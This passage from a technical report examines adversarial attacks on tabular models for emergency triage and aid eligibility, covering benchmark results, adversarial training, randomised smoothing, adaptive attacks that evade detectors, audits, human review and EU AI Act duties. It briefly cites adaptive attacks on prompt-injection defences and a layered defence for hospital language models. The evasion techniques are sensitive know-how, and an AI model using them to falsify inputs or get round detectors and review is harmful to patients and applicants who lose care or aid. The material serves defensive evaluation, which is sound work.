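where Δ(*x*) is the set of perturbations allowed for record *x*. The software alternates between the two parts of the formula. It first attacks each training record, usually with projected gradient descent, to approximate the inner maximum. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered records, and attacks again because the model has changed. With ten attack steps for every adjustment, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

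For a weighted sum, the weights directly give the worst perturbation, so there is no need to search for it. In the triage formula used earlier, a budget of 0.05 standard deviations reduces every patient's margin by 0.145. Training therefore counts the patient who scored 0.12 above the "urgent" threshold as misclassified, and it reduces such errors by shrinking weights that add little accuracy. Strategy-robust rules also shrink weights, but according to how easily people can change each feature.

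The method assumes that the correct answer *y* stays the same after the perturbation. This is reasonable if someone writes 101 for a pulse of 99. But with a larger budget of half a standard deviation, or 10 beats a minute, the model also learns to ignore real differences between patients, which can make it less sensitive to illness.

### Results on tabular data

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested adversarial training on five neural network designs. Each network was attacked with the Constrained Adaptive Attack, the two-stage search for feasible perturbations described earlier. The table gives the percentage of deaths among intensive-care patients that each network predicted.

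| Network | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 45.9 | 77.3 | 65.1 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 66.6 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 50.3 | 72.1 | 52.1 |
| STG | 77.7 | 50.3 | 62.6 | 45.2 |
| TabNet | 79.8 | 5.3 | 98.4 | 58.4 |

Adversarial training made four of the five networks more robust to attack, though VIME improved only slightly. It made STG worse both with and without an attack. STG's decline under attack may be larger than the table shows, because Djilani and colleagues measured 63.6% for the same model under the same attack before adversarial training.

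TabNet appears to have gained the most, but its scores are suspicious. The benchmark counts only patients who died, so a model that predicted death for everybody would score 100%. The rise from 79.8% to 98.4% on unaltered records suggests that TabNet became more prone to predicting death, which would mean many false alarms in a hospital. On the loan data it did the opposite and identified no bad loans.

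The other loan results were just as uneven. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's accuracy on bad loans under attack from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from zero to 63.0%, and both also did slightly better on unaltered records. STG, the most robust network before adversarial training at 53.6%, fell to 12.1%. Without an attack, the share of bad loans it identified fell from 66.4% to 15.6%. A developer therefore has to retest each model after adversarial training, on both classes of case.

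Adding artificial training records sometimes helped further. One simple method, which combines half the fields of one record with half the fields of another from the same class, was often the best, but none was best in every case. On phishing addresses, an attack with ten times the usual budget reduced adversarially trained TabNet's accuracy to zero, but accuracy stayed above 40% when the training also included artificial records.

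Djilani and colleagues adapted the idea to tabular foundation models. Adversarial training of the models' parameters hardly helped. Altering some of the labelled examples that the models consult worked better. On the intensive-care data, this raised accuracy under attack from about 31% to 52% for one model and 55% for the other. Overall accuracy on unaltered records fell only slightly, by 0.4 percentage points for the first model and 2.1 for the second.

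Newer results for fraud and credit models also favour adversarial training. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) scores models from 0 to 1 on how well they rank the rare bad cases first. On loan data, where a random ranking scores about 0.20, an ordinary neural network scored 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under one. After adversarial training, it scored 0.316 under attack. The gains were smaller on two sets of card transactions, where scores rose from 0.412 to 0.453 and from 0.501 to 0.577.

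### Randomised smoothing

A model that resists the attack used in training may still be fooled by a stronger one. Certified robustness is a proof that, for a given input, no perturbation below a stated size can change the output, whatever attack produces it. The most flexible way to get such a proof is *randomised smoothing*, which works with almost any model. The software makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to the numerical fields, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common decision.

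Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, and let *p* be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading decision. If there are two possible decisions, no change shorter than

*r* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. For a system with more than two outputs, such as the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general form

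*r* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where *p*₁ is a lower bound for the leading output and *p*₂ an upper bound for the runner-up.

The two-class formula is easiest to understand with a straight decision boundary at distance *r* from the record. Noise moves each copy towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount, so a share Φ(*r*/*σ*) of the copies stays on the original side. Setting this share equal to *p* and solving for *r* gives the formula. A straight boundary is the worst case, because with any other shape and the same *p*, an attacker has to move the record at least as far.

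For the patient with a score of 0.12, about 56.4% of noisy copies would come out as "urgent" with *σ* = 0.5. This gives a distance of 0.081, which exactly matches the shortest distance to the threshold calculated earlier. Smoothing can prove how close a borderline patient is to the threshold but can't move the patient further away, so the guarantee is weakest for the cases that are easiest to manipulate.

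The software can only estimate *p*, so the number of copies limits the distance it can prove. If all 100 copies agree, *p* is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed distance at *σ* = 0.5 is 0.75. If 10,000 copies all agree, the distance is 1.60. For a small triage model, 10,000 runs may take only seconds. For a large model that reads text and images, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 500 seconds per case on a high-end processor.

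Other methods avoid random sampling. One feeds a range of inputs, such as every pulse from 95 to 105, through a neural network and calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could produce. If the output range stays on one side of the decision threshold, no input in the original range can change the decision. Cullen and colleagues note that these methods restrict how the network can be designed and trained, and that they need a great deal of computation for large models. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) adds that certified methods often scale poorly to tables with many fields and mixed constraints.

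### What the distance means for vital signs

The guaranteed distance of 0.64 applies to the combined change across the whole record. If one standard deviation is 20 beats a minute for heart rate and 5 breaths a minute for breathing rate, as in the earlier example, an attacker could change heart rate alone by up to 12.8 beats a minute, or breathing rate alone by up to 3.2 breaths a minute, without altering the decision. If both change by the same number of standard deviations, the limits fall to about 9 beats and 2.3 breaths a minute.

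Suppose a nurse enters a pulse of 130 for a patient whose real pulse is 97. The change is 33 beats, or 1.65 standard deviations, so the guarantee for the correct record doesn't cover it, and the decision might change.

A falsified record can also receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest record with a different decision, which doesn't show whether someone has already altered the data. A patient whose pulse was falsely recorded as 130 might be certified as "urgent" with a larger distance than a borderline patient with an accurate record. The certificate is useful only if the hospital has another reason to believe that nobody changed the record by more than the certified distance, because then the accurate record would have received the same decision. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by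 showing them which nearby records are not worth trying.

More noise can extend the distance for clear cases, but it also hides real differences. With *σ* = 0.5, the typical noise added to a pulse is 10 beats a minute. A model trained without such noise may make more mistakes on records that no one has tampered with.

A hospital need not decide by simple majority. Delattre and colleagues use a threshold *τ* for the share of noisy copies that trigger an alert, which changes the distance for a patient who gets the alert to

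*r* = *σ* · (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*τ*)).

Suppose a hospital rates a patient urgent if the model rates at least 20% of the copies urgent, rather than a majority. For an urgent patient with *p* = 0.9, the guaranteed distance rises from 0.64 to 1.06. But for a non-urgent patient with *p* = 0.1, it falls from 0.64 to 0.22. The lower threshold protects better against under-triage but makes it easier to jump the queue.

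### Categories and impossible copies

Household records also contain categories, such as occupation, which the formula above does not cover. Delattre and colleagues smooth both kinds of field at once by adding noise to the numbers and randomly replacing some categories. They prove that separate guarantees for numbers and categories can't simply be combined, because an attacker can change both. On census records, the method certified more than 30% of cases out to a distance of 1.9 standard deviations when the attacker could change only numbers. When the attacker could also change two categories, it certified none beyond 0.75 standard deviations.

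Noise can also create impossible records, such as one with a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proves that discarding these copies and counting the votes among the rest can give a false guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, the usual formula guarantees that the decision stays the same within a distance of 0.191, but it changes at 0.1.

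The safe method also counts the discarded copies. Suppose the software discards nine in ten copies as impossible, and 90% of the remainder are urgent. Using 0.9 in the usual formula gives 0.64 at *σ* = 0.5. But as shares of all copies, 9% are possible and urgent, and 1% are possible but not urgent. With those shares, the general formula gives about 0.25.

Khilji and colleagues also show when the simpler calculation is valid. The possible records must form a convex set, which means that every point on a straight line between two possible records is also possible. Minimum and maximum values meet this condition, as does the rule that systolic pressure must exceed diastolic, but a rule that allows either of two separate ranges does not.

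### Guarantees for decision trees

The exact attack on tree ensembles described earlier can also certify a decision, if the optimisation program proves that no record within the budget gets a different one. This method needs no noise, but on a large ensemble it is as slow as the attack.

A faster check treats each tree separately. It finds every leaf the altered record could reach, takes the worst of these values in each tree and adds them together. If the total stays on the right side of the threshold, no attack within the budget can succeed. If it doesn't, the model may still be safe.

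For example, suppose a patient has a pulse of 104 and the attacker can change it by up to 6 beats per minute. The patient counts as urgent if the total score is above zero.

| Altered pulse | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 to 100 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 101 to 108 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 109 or 110 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

The worst values from the two trees add up to −0.3, so the fast check can't certify the decision. But getting both values would require a pulse both below 101 and above 108, which is impossible. The exact check includes only combinations that one record could produce, and it proves that the patient stays urgent.

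Developers can also make decision trees more robust during training. An ordinary algorithm chooses the cut-off that best separates the two classes. A robust algorithm chooses the cut-off that best separates them after an attacker has pushed cases within *ε* of it to the wrong side wherever this increases the error. It therefore tends to put cut-offs in gaps between cases, where few are close enough to push across.

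Randomised smoothing also works with trees, but not reliably. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that tree ensembles trained without noise were often too unstable to certify, so the smoothed model frequently gave no answer. In two cases, though, it certified 74% and 80% of decisions. There is less evidence on how well hardened trees resist attack in practice. Simonetto, Djilani, Zeng and their colleagues tested adversarial training only on neural networks, although many hospitals and lenders use trees.

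### Filters and detectors

A filter changes or rejects suspicious inputs before they reach the model. Zeng and colleagues tested one that pulled any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. When the model was under attack, the filter did not change its score on loan data and lowered its scores on the two sets of card transactions, from 0.412 to 0.367 and from 0.501 to 0.326. The attack moved each field by no more than 0.1 standard deviations, so it rarely produced values extreme enough for the filter to change. The filter may also have removed genuine extreme values that helped to identify fraud.

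Detectors look for subtler signs of manipulation, often with a second model trained on altered records. Even a fairly accurate detector creates a lot of work if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 aid applications are manipulated, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 80 manipulated applications and 495 honest ones, so about six in seven flagged applications will be honest.

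An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for a record that fools both models, by maximising

*L*(*x*′, *y*) − *λ* · *D*(*x*′),

where *D* is the detector's suspicion score and *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives it. This is an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. It uses the same method that keeps altered records consistent, with suspicion taking the place of broken rules. If the detector's scores are secret, the attacker can train a substitute or learn from which records get through.

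### Why strong-looking defences failed

Many defences looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. Cullen and colleagues describe an early cycle of defence and attack in image recognition. Adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, so researchers developed multi-step ones. Others responded with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities the first produces, but attackers later defeated that too.

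Some of these defences made the gradient useless without making the model robust. Suppose a hospital rounds each pulse to the nearest multiple of 5 before passing it to the model. A change from 101 to 102 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a standard gradient attack gets stuck. But a change from 102 to 103 raises the rounded value from 100 to 105. An attacker can find this jump by trying a few values, or by leaving out the rounding when calculating the gradient.

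The problem persists in recent work. Djilani and colleagues used altered examples to harden a foundation model that detects phishing addresses. They generated the examples with only the gradient stage of the Constrained Adaptive Attack. The hardened model kept 94.7% accuracy against that stage alone but 25.9% against the full attack, almost the same as the original model's 25.2%. An evaluator who tested only with the gradient stage would have concluded that the defence almost fully worked.

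Such weak tests may be common. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that adversarial training was the most common defence, used in 18 studies, but that researchers had rarely tested attacks against defended models. Delattre and colleagues cite work that reports adaptive attackers have also weakened many defences against prompt injection.

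Certified methods have guarantees that cover every attack within a stated distance. If Simonetto and colleagues meant to include these methods, they went too far in 2024 when they wrote that only defences based on adversarial training were reliable against evasion, and that all others failed against an attacker who knew about them. Delattre and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on their own certified system with 20 cases and did not break it. An attacker's best option against a valid certificate is a larger change, or a kind of change the proof doesn't cover.

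### Testing a system before use

A hospital or aid agency can run its own attacks before it adopts a model. It first needs to set a budget, which is the most an attack may change each input. A hospital could ask two nurses to measure the same patients independently and set the budget for each vital sign at the usual difference between their readings, since a change of this size would pass for ordinary variation. A second, larger budget could represent false entries that nobody would check. For aid applications, the agency should list which answers an applicant controls and estimate how hard each would be to change.

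The attack also has to follow the rules of the data while it searches, because discarding impossible records afterwards can make a vulnerable model look almost safe. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on a test set of roughly 27,000 loans. The common shortcut of running an unrestricted attack and then discarding the impossible records left an average of only 3.7 successful attacks. An attack with the same budget that kept the loan amount, interest rate and repayments consistent, and changed only fields under the borrower's control, produced an average of 2,832.3.

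A test that gives the attacker too much control can also mislead, by making a model look easier to fool than it is. On one set of card transactions, an attack that kept every category valid succeeded 93.7 times on average. When the researchers also froze the fields that a fraudster could not change, the average fell to 4.3, because the model relied mostly on those fields.

An evaluator needs several different attacks, including at least one that doesn't use gradients and one adapted to any defence in place. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) offers a free tool, AURORA, that runs five attacks and reports a combined result and a worst case based on the most effective attack for each goal. An evaluator can be stricter by taking the worst result for each record. If two attacks each reverse 20% of decisions, but on different records,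 an attacker who tries both will reverse 40%.

AURORA also gives less weight to attacks that make large changes. An attack that changes a record by one and a half times the tool's limit counts as only 55% of a success. This avoids exaggerating the danger from absurd records, but it can hide a real danger. For example, leaving out a motorcycle may be a large numerical change but still easy to get away with. The tool's limit comes from typical values in the data, so an agency should check it against what its staff would notice.

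Even if attacks on 300 randomly chosen records change none of the decisions, the true success rate of those attacks could still be about 1%.

### Counting displaced people

Accuracy alone doesn't measure how much harm an attack would do. A triage test should count urgent patients whom the attack moves down separately from less urgent patients whom it moves up, and estimate how many minutes each change adds to other people's waits. An aid test should rerun the whole ranking after the attack and count everyone who loses a place they would have had without it.

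Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, which go to those with the lowest predicted consumption. The 30 applicants ranked 86th to 115th have predicted consumption within 2 cents of each other.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who alter their data | 200, ranked 501st to 700th | 15, ranked 101st to 115th |
| Fall in each one's prediction | 10 cents | 2 cents |
| Average change across all applicants | 2 cents | 0.03 cents |
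| People displaced | 0 | 15 |

Attack A changes the predictions far more than attack B but moves nobody into the top 100. Attack B has almost no effect on the average, yet it causes 15 people to lose their aid. A test that searched for the largest prediction error would find attack A and miss the people attack B displaced.

*Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) identifies a similar problem when the mix of applicants changes. Its example is an emergency department with two kinds of patient. The first kind has unpredictable outcomes but almost never needs intensive treatment. The second kind is easier to predict, but some of these patients need treatment much more than others. A test that looks for the population with the worst accuracy will choose one full of the first kind, although mistakes about them hardly matter. A population full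 of the second kind is more dangerous, because the model has to choose correctly among people who compete for the same treatment.

The researchers measured this effect with US census data. They treated the residents of each state as competing for a limited number of places, and searched for the most damaging changes in population. In a task that targeted people on low incomes, the change that most reduced accuracy caused, on average, only 14% as much allocation loss as the change that most harmed allocation. An agency that tested only accuracy would have underestimated the worst-case allocation loss by a factor of about seven.

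Ren and colleagues changed the mix of people without altering anyone's record. Their figure therefore can't be used to estimate the damage from manipulation, but the same mistake is possible when an attack search aims only to reduce accuracy. A hospital can avoid it by running its attacks on complete groups of same-day arrivals, including some from a winter surge, when more patients compete for each bed.

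## Checks, human review and legal duties around the model

If a nurse types 130 for a pulse of 97, even a model that resists every small perturbation will score the patient as if the pulse were 130. Hospitals and aid agencies therefore need safeguards that don't depend on the model. They can check data before it reaches the model, reduce what someone can gain from a false record, and give people a way to overturn the result. European Union law will require some of these safeguards from late 2027, but much humanitarian work takes place where that law doesn't apply.

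### Checking facts at the source

No institution can verify every field, so it makes sense to start with those that are easy to falsify and often change the decision. A hospital can take heart rate and oxygen saturation straight from the monitor. An aid agency can visit a home or consult a livestock register. In the German transplant cases, the dialysis unit's treatment log would have shown that a patient never had dialysis.

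Checks stop false entries in the fields they cover. They miss changes people make to their actual circumstances, such as moving animals to a cousin's farm before the visit, and they miss tampering at the source. For example, if a doctor swaps a blood sample, a laboratory that sends its results directly to the allocation system will report the creatinine level of the swapped sample.

An agency can deter lies without checking everyone. As in Georgia, a household weighs the gain *G* from a successful lie against the loss *L* from a sanction, so lying loses money on average once the chance of getting caught is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the only consequence is refusal, *L* is zero and the agency would have to catch every lie. If a liar also loses three later payments of the same size, a 25% chance is enough. Harsher penalties reduce the number of visits needed, but an honest family that an inspector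 wrongly accuses would lose all four payments.

### Signatures and logs

A digital signature makes it possible to detect changes to data after collection. A scanner uses a secret key to compute a short code from each image, and the hospital's software checks that the code still matches. If malware changes even one pixel between the scanner and the model, the check fails. Signing would also expose altered coordinates in a satellite file. It can't detect manipulation that happened before the device signed the data, such as a heated thermometer or a pattern painted on a roof, and an attacker who steals the key can sign altered data.

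Photographs from the public are harder to authenticate. WITNESS, an organisation that helps human rights workers and journalists verify footage, describes two tools. C2PA is a technical standard for recording how a picture was made and edited, and watermarks such as Google's SynthID invisibly mark a picture as AI-generated. An agency can infer little from a picture that has neither, because a hoaxer can choose a generator without a watermark and most genuine photographs of a flood come from ordinary phones and messaging apps. Software that looks for signs of AI generation is 85–90% accurate at best, according to WITNESS, and works less well on compressed files and in less widely spoken languages.

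Provenance records may be more useful for defending real pictures against claims that they are fake. About a third of the cases that reach WITNESS's deepfake rapid-response team involve people denying that a real event occurred. An official who wanted to keep relief away from a town could call its photographs fake, without altering any input.

Logs record who entered or changed each value, and when. They don't prevent manipulation, but an auditor can compare them with the original chart. For example, the log would record a nurse changing a pulse from 97 to 130 at 14:05. But if the nurse entered 130 from the start, the log would contain only the false value, and the auditor would need the monitor's record to detect it.

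### Independent sources

A second source helps when an attacker controls only one. Suppose each of two sources fails to expose a false claim 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail only 1% of the time. But if the two rely on the same underlying data in a share *c* of cases, and so fail together, the rate is

0.1*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*),

which is 5.5% when *c* is one half.

It can be hard to notice that two AI outputs depend on the same data. *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response* (2022) describes a realistic example. A company uses AI to select or clean satellite images of a flood. An analyst uses another model to turn them into a flood map, and a planning team feeds the map into a third model to find the worst-affected people and a route to them. The responders receive both the map and the route, which look like separate sources but depend on the same images,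 so one altered image would distort both.

People can also correct the wrong system. If responders arrive at an empty village, they may blame the flood map when the route planner was at fault, and the analyst may then retrain a good model on false feedback. The paper offers this as a thought experiment and recommends mapping the flow of information and testing the whole chain together. Mapping this flow would also help an agency worried about attacks identify the inputs that several systems share, which are the ones most worth protecting.

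When two sources disagree about a claim, the agency has to decide whether to pay. If it pays only when both support the claim, an attacker can block aid by falsifying one of them. If it pays when either does, an attacker can obtain money with a single forgery. The agency can avoid both problems by investigating disagreements, as long as someone has time to do it.

### Limits on repeated queries

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, propose four layers of protection for language models in hospitals. The first verifies the user's identity and limits the number of requests, and the second screens the text for known attacks. After the model answers, the third blocks any action outside the model's permitted tasks, and in the fourth a clinician approves important actions such as changing a record. The article is a viewpoint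 and did not test the layers. If the model only displays a triage level, the last two layers would do little, because a wrong level involves no forbidden action and changes no record.

Limits on requests make it harder to find a threshold by trial and error, but they have to be very low. Even three requests would narrow the search for a heart-rate cut-off from 64 possible values to eight. A hospital can't set the limit that low, because nurses have good reason to enter new readings when a patient gets worse. It could instead hide the suggested level until the nurse has entered all the vital signs, and log any later change.

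In aid programmes, limiting requests per phone number would not stop someone with many SIM cards, such as the fraudster who used 30 to study a lender's decisions. Goh and colleagues suggest limits per internet address to prevent overload, but hundreds of honest applicants in a refugee camp may share one connection. Limits also don't help against people who already know the formula, as officials did in Colombia, or who practise on a copy of the model.

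Reassessment is a slower way to query the model repeatedly. In Georgia, the latest interview replaced the old score. If the agency averaged the two scores, a family one point above the threshold would need a second score at least one point below it. Averaging would reduce the benefit of trying again, whether the lower score came from false answers or luck. It would also delay help for families whose circumstances had worsened, so the agency would need an exception for events such as a death or a lost job.

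### Audits near the threshold

Suppose an agency accepts 4,000 households, 600 of them within two points of the threshold, and can afford 300 visits. If it chooses households at random, each has a 7.5% chance of a visit, below the 25% needed for deterrence in the example above. If it visits only the 600 borderline households, their chance rises to 50%, but a household can then avoid any check by lowering its score a few more points.

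A compromise is to make 200 visits near the threshold and 100 elsewhere. Borderline households then have a 33% chance of a visit, and the others about 3%. A 3% chance is too small to deter many people, but the 100 random visits show whether cheating has moved away from the threshold. If they all find accurate records, the agency can be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of the records for non-borderline households are false.

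The density test can show which districts to audit first. A hospital should check cases on both sides of a threshold, because staff under pressure may move patients down as well as up. Audits also find honest mistakes, which may be more common than manipulation.

### When the data are suspect

An institution needs to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. In an emergency department, a nurse can measure the vital signs again and assign the triage level by hand. An aid agency can pay part of the money at once and the rest after a visit. If the aid is worth 100 and the first instalment is 25, a false claim that fails the later check costs the agency only 25, and an honest family still gets some money while it waits. A disaster agency could issue warnings based on one forecast but require a second before it spends its fund.

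A fallback limits the damage only from manipulation that somebody has noticed, and an attacker can trigger it on purpose. If a hospital switches to manual triage whenever 5% of readings look wrong, someone can cause delays by corrupting 5% of the readings. The hospital can reduce this risk by distrusting the affected monitor or account instead of the whole system, and by practising manual triage often enough for staff to manage a full waiting room.

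### Review bands

A review band sends every case near the threshold to a person. Suppose households with a score of 50 or less qualify for aid. The agency automatically accepts those below 47, rejects those above 53 and gives the rest to a caseworker. A household with a true score of 52 previously had to lower its score by two points to qualify. To be accepted without review, it now has to lower its score by more than five.

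In general, a review band that extends *h* points on each side of the threshold adds *h* points to the change an attacker needs, but it also gives reviewers more cases. If 2% of applicants fall within each point, a band of three points on each side covers 12% of them, or 1,200 out of 10,000. Extending it by one point on each side would add another 400 cases.

The band catches small changes only if the caseworker checks the facts, because a caseworker who sees just the altered record has no reason to reject it. It misses applicants who alter their scores enough to be accepted without review, for example by claiming a score of 46. It also creates a new target at its outer edge. A household at 54 would be rejected automatically, but lowering its score by one point sends the case to a caseworker. If caseworkers approve half of such cases, that point is worth half a payment on average. A few random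 checks on automatic acceptances make it riskier to skip the band. Drawing the edges at random for each case would make them harder to target but would have the same drawbacks as other randomised rules.

### Payments that fall gradually

An agency can also replace a fixed payment with a sloped one, so that a household gains less by crossing the eligibility cutoff. For example, a fixed payment might give 100 to every household scoring 50 or less. A sloped payment might give 100 for scores up to 40, then fall by 5 for each additional point, reaching zero at 60. The table shows what three households gain under each scheme by lowering their scores by two points.

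| True score | Fixed, honest | Fixed, shifted | Gain | Sloped, honest | Sloped, shifted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| 51 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 25 | 10 |

The sloped payment cuts the largest gain from 100 to 10, but it lets many more households gain. If there are 100 households at each point of the scale, both designs cost the same when everyone is honest. If everyone shifts by two points, the fixed payment loses 20,000 because 200 households gain 100 each, and the sloped payment loses the same amount because roughly 2,000 households gain about 10 each.

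The sloped payment therefore saves money only if manipulation is costly. If a two-point lie costs a household 30 in trouble and risk, lying is worthwhile for 200 households under the fixed payment and none under the sloped payment. If the lie costs only 5, it is worthwhile for about 2,000 households under the sloped payment, ten times as many as under the fixed payment. Payments rose gradually in the Kenyan experiment, and participants still changed how they used their phones.

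A slope also limits what honest households lose to scoring errors. A household whose score is wrong by two points loses at most 10 instead of 100. But a household with a score of 45 gets 25 less than under the fixed payment, so that households between 50 and 60 can receive something. The smallest payments may also cost more to deliver than they are worth.

Waiting time can be divided in this way, although hospital beds can't. A department could give level-3 patients a one-hour head start over level-4 patients instead of always putting them first. A patient who obtained level 3 by exaggerating would then overtake only level-4 patients who had arrived less than an hour earlier. This would be dangerous for the most urgent levels, because a patient with a real emergency can't wait behind someone who arrived earlier.

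### When staff follow wrong advice

Many of these safeguards end with a person reviewing a case, often with the model's answer in view. Experiments on human review have mostly tested ordinary or planted errors rather than attacks, but the reviewer's task is the same either way.

Experience helps less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

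| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists were not working under their normal conditions in the experiment, and mammogram grades leave more room for judgement than some triage decisions.

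Explaining a model's advice may not stop clinicians from being misled by it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. Advice from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was too small to show that the explanations helped.

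The form of a model's advice can affect whether its bias influences people's decisions. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls about mental health emergencies and choose between sending medical help and sending the police. Without AI, their choices showed no bias by race or religion. When a biased model told them what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same model flagged a risk of violence without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

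A triage screen could apply this by showing that a patient's breathing rate is high and letting the nurse choose the level before revealing the model's choice. That would protect against a manipulated recommendation, but not against a false breathing rate. The reviewer also needs the original document, since the physicians who saw only manipulated summaries of discharge letters noticed almost nothing wrong.

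Workload makes careful review less likely. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a visit (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*). If the same rate held for three extra reminders, acceptance would fall to about a third of its original level. These were routine reminders, not warnings of manipulation, but a hospital that flags too many records should expect staff to start dismissing the flags.

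An attacker could deliberately overload human reviewers with suspicious-looking records. If a department sends 120 cases a day to review and each takes five minutes, review takes ten hours of staff time. Sixty more records would add five hours, and staff would have to rush or leave some cases unreviewed. Before relying on human review, a hospital should insert known errors into simulated cases at realistic workloads and measure how many its own staff correct.

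### Appeals

Appeals let people correct errors that reviewers miss. A 2026 opinion article in The National contrasts two refugees. Razia, in a Rohingya camp in Bangladesh, was wrongly removed from a food register, but a chatbot passed the case to a human decision-maker and Razia was reinstated within a day. Azmat, who is elderly and could not update a biometric record, lost support and found nobody with the power to restore it. The two stories illustrate that an appeal must reach someone with the authority to change the decision, though they can't show how often appeals succeed.

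People can appeal only if they know that something went wrong. Applicant C, whom D displaced in the ten-person example, had no way to know. Even if C appealed, rechecking C's own record would give the same score and refusal. A patient who waits behind someone wrongly assigned level 2 is in the same position, and the delay would be over before anyone could hear an appeal.

An agency can help such people without waiting for them to complain. If it keeps the full ranking, it can remove the false records that an audit finds, run the selection again and offer the freed places to the next people on the list. If 20 of 290 places turn out to have gone to false records, 20 more applicants can get aid, though late. Hospitals can reassess waiting patients at regular intervals, which also catches those whose condition has worsened.

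People can also use appeals to manipulate decisions, as the reinterviews in Georgia suggest, and confident or well-connected people are more likely to appeal. An agency can reduce both problems by asking for evidence of the disputed fact instead of a new set of answers, and by letting local staff file appeals for people who can't read or have no phone.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. It also covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending emergency services or triage emergency patients.

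Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples, which the Act defines as inputs designed to make a model err. The article suggests backup or fail-safe plans for robustness, but sets no minimum success rate against attacks and no perturbation budget. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines these provisions in light of machine-learning research, to inform the technical standards that will have to supply such details. Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the duties.

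It is also unclear how far the article covers insiders. Its general security rule concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but the German doctors who falsified transplant data were authorised users, and an aid applicant has permission to fill in the form. The rule on adversarial examples doesn't specify who made them, and the article separately requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people. A court could therefore read the article broadly, but a supplier could argue that dealing with ordinary lies is the hospital's responsibility.

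Article 26 of the Act gives the hospital or agency that uses a system, called the deployer, its own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty does not expressly include checking whether the data are true, so the Act may not compel a hospital to verify a pulse reading at the source.

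Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for audits on Germany's three-year cycle, so a transplant programme would need to keep its logs much longer.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design systems that their overseers can understand, override and stop. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, though the mammography results suggest that awareness alone may not be enough. Public bodies also have duties relevant to appeals. Before first using a system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including their arrangements for complaints, and they must tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. None of these provisions requires an agency to look for people who lost their place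 because of someone else's false data.

### When the duties apply

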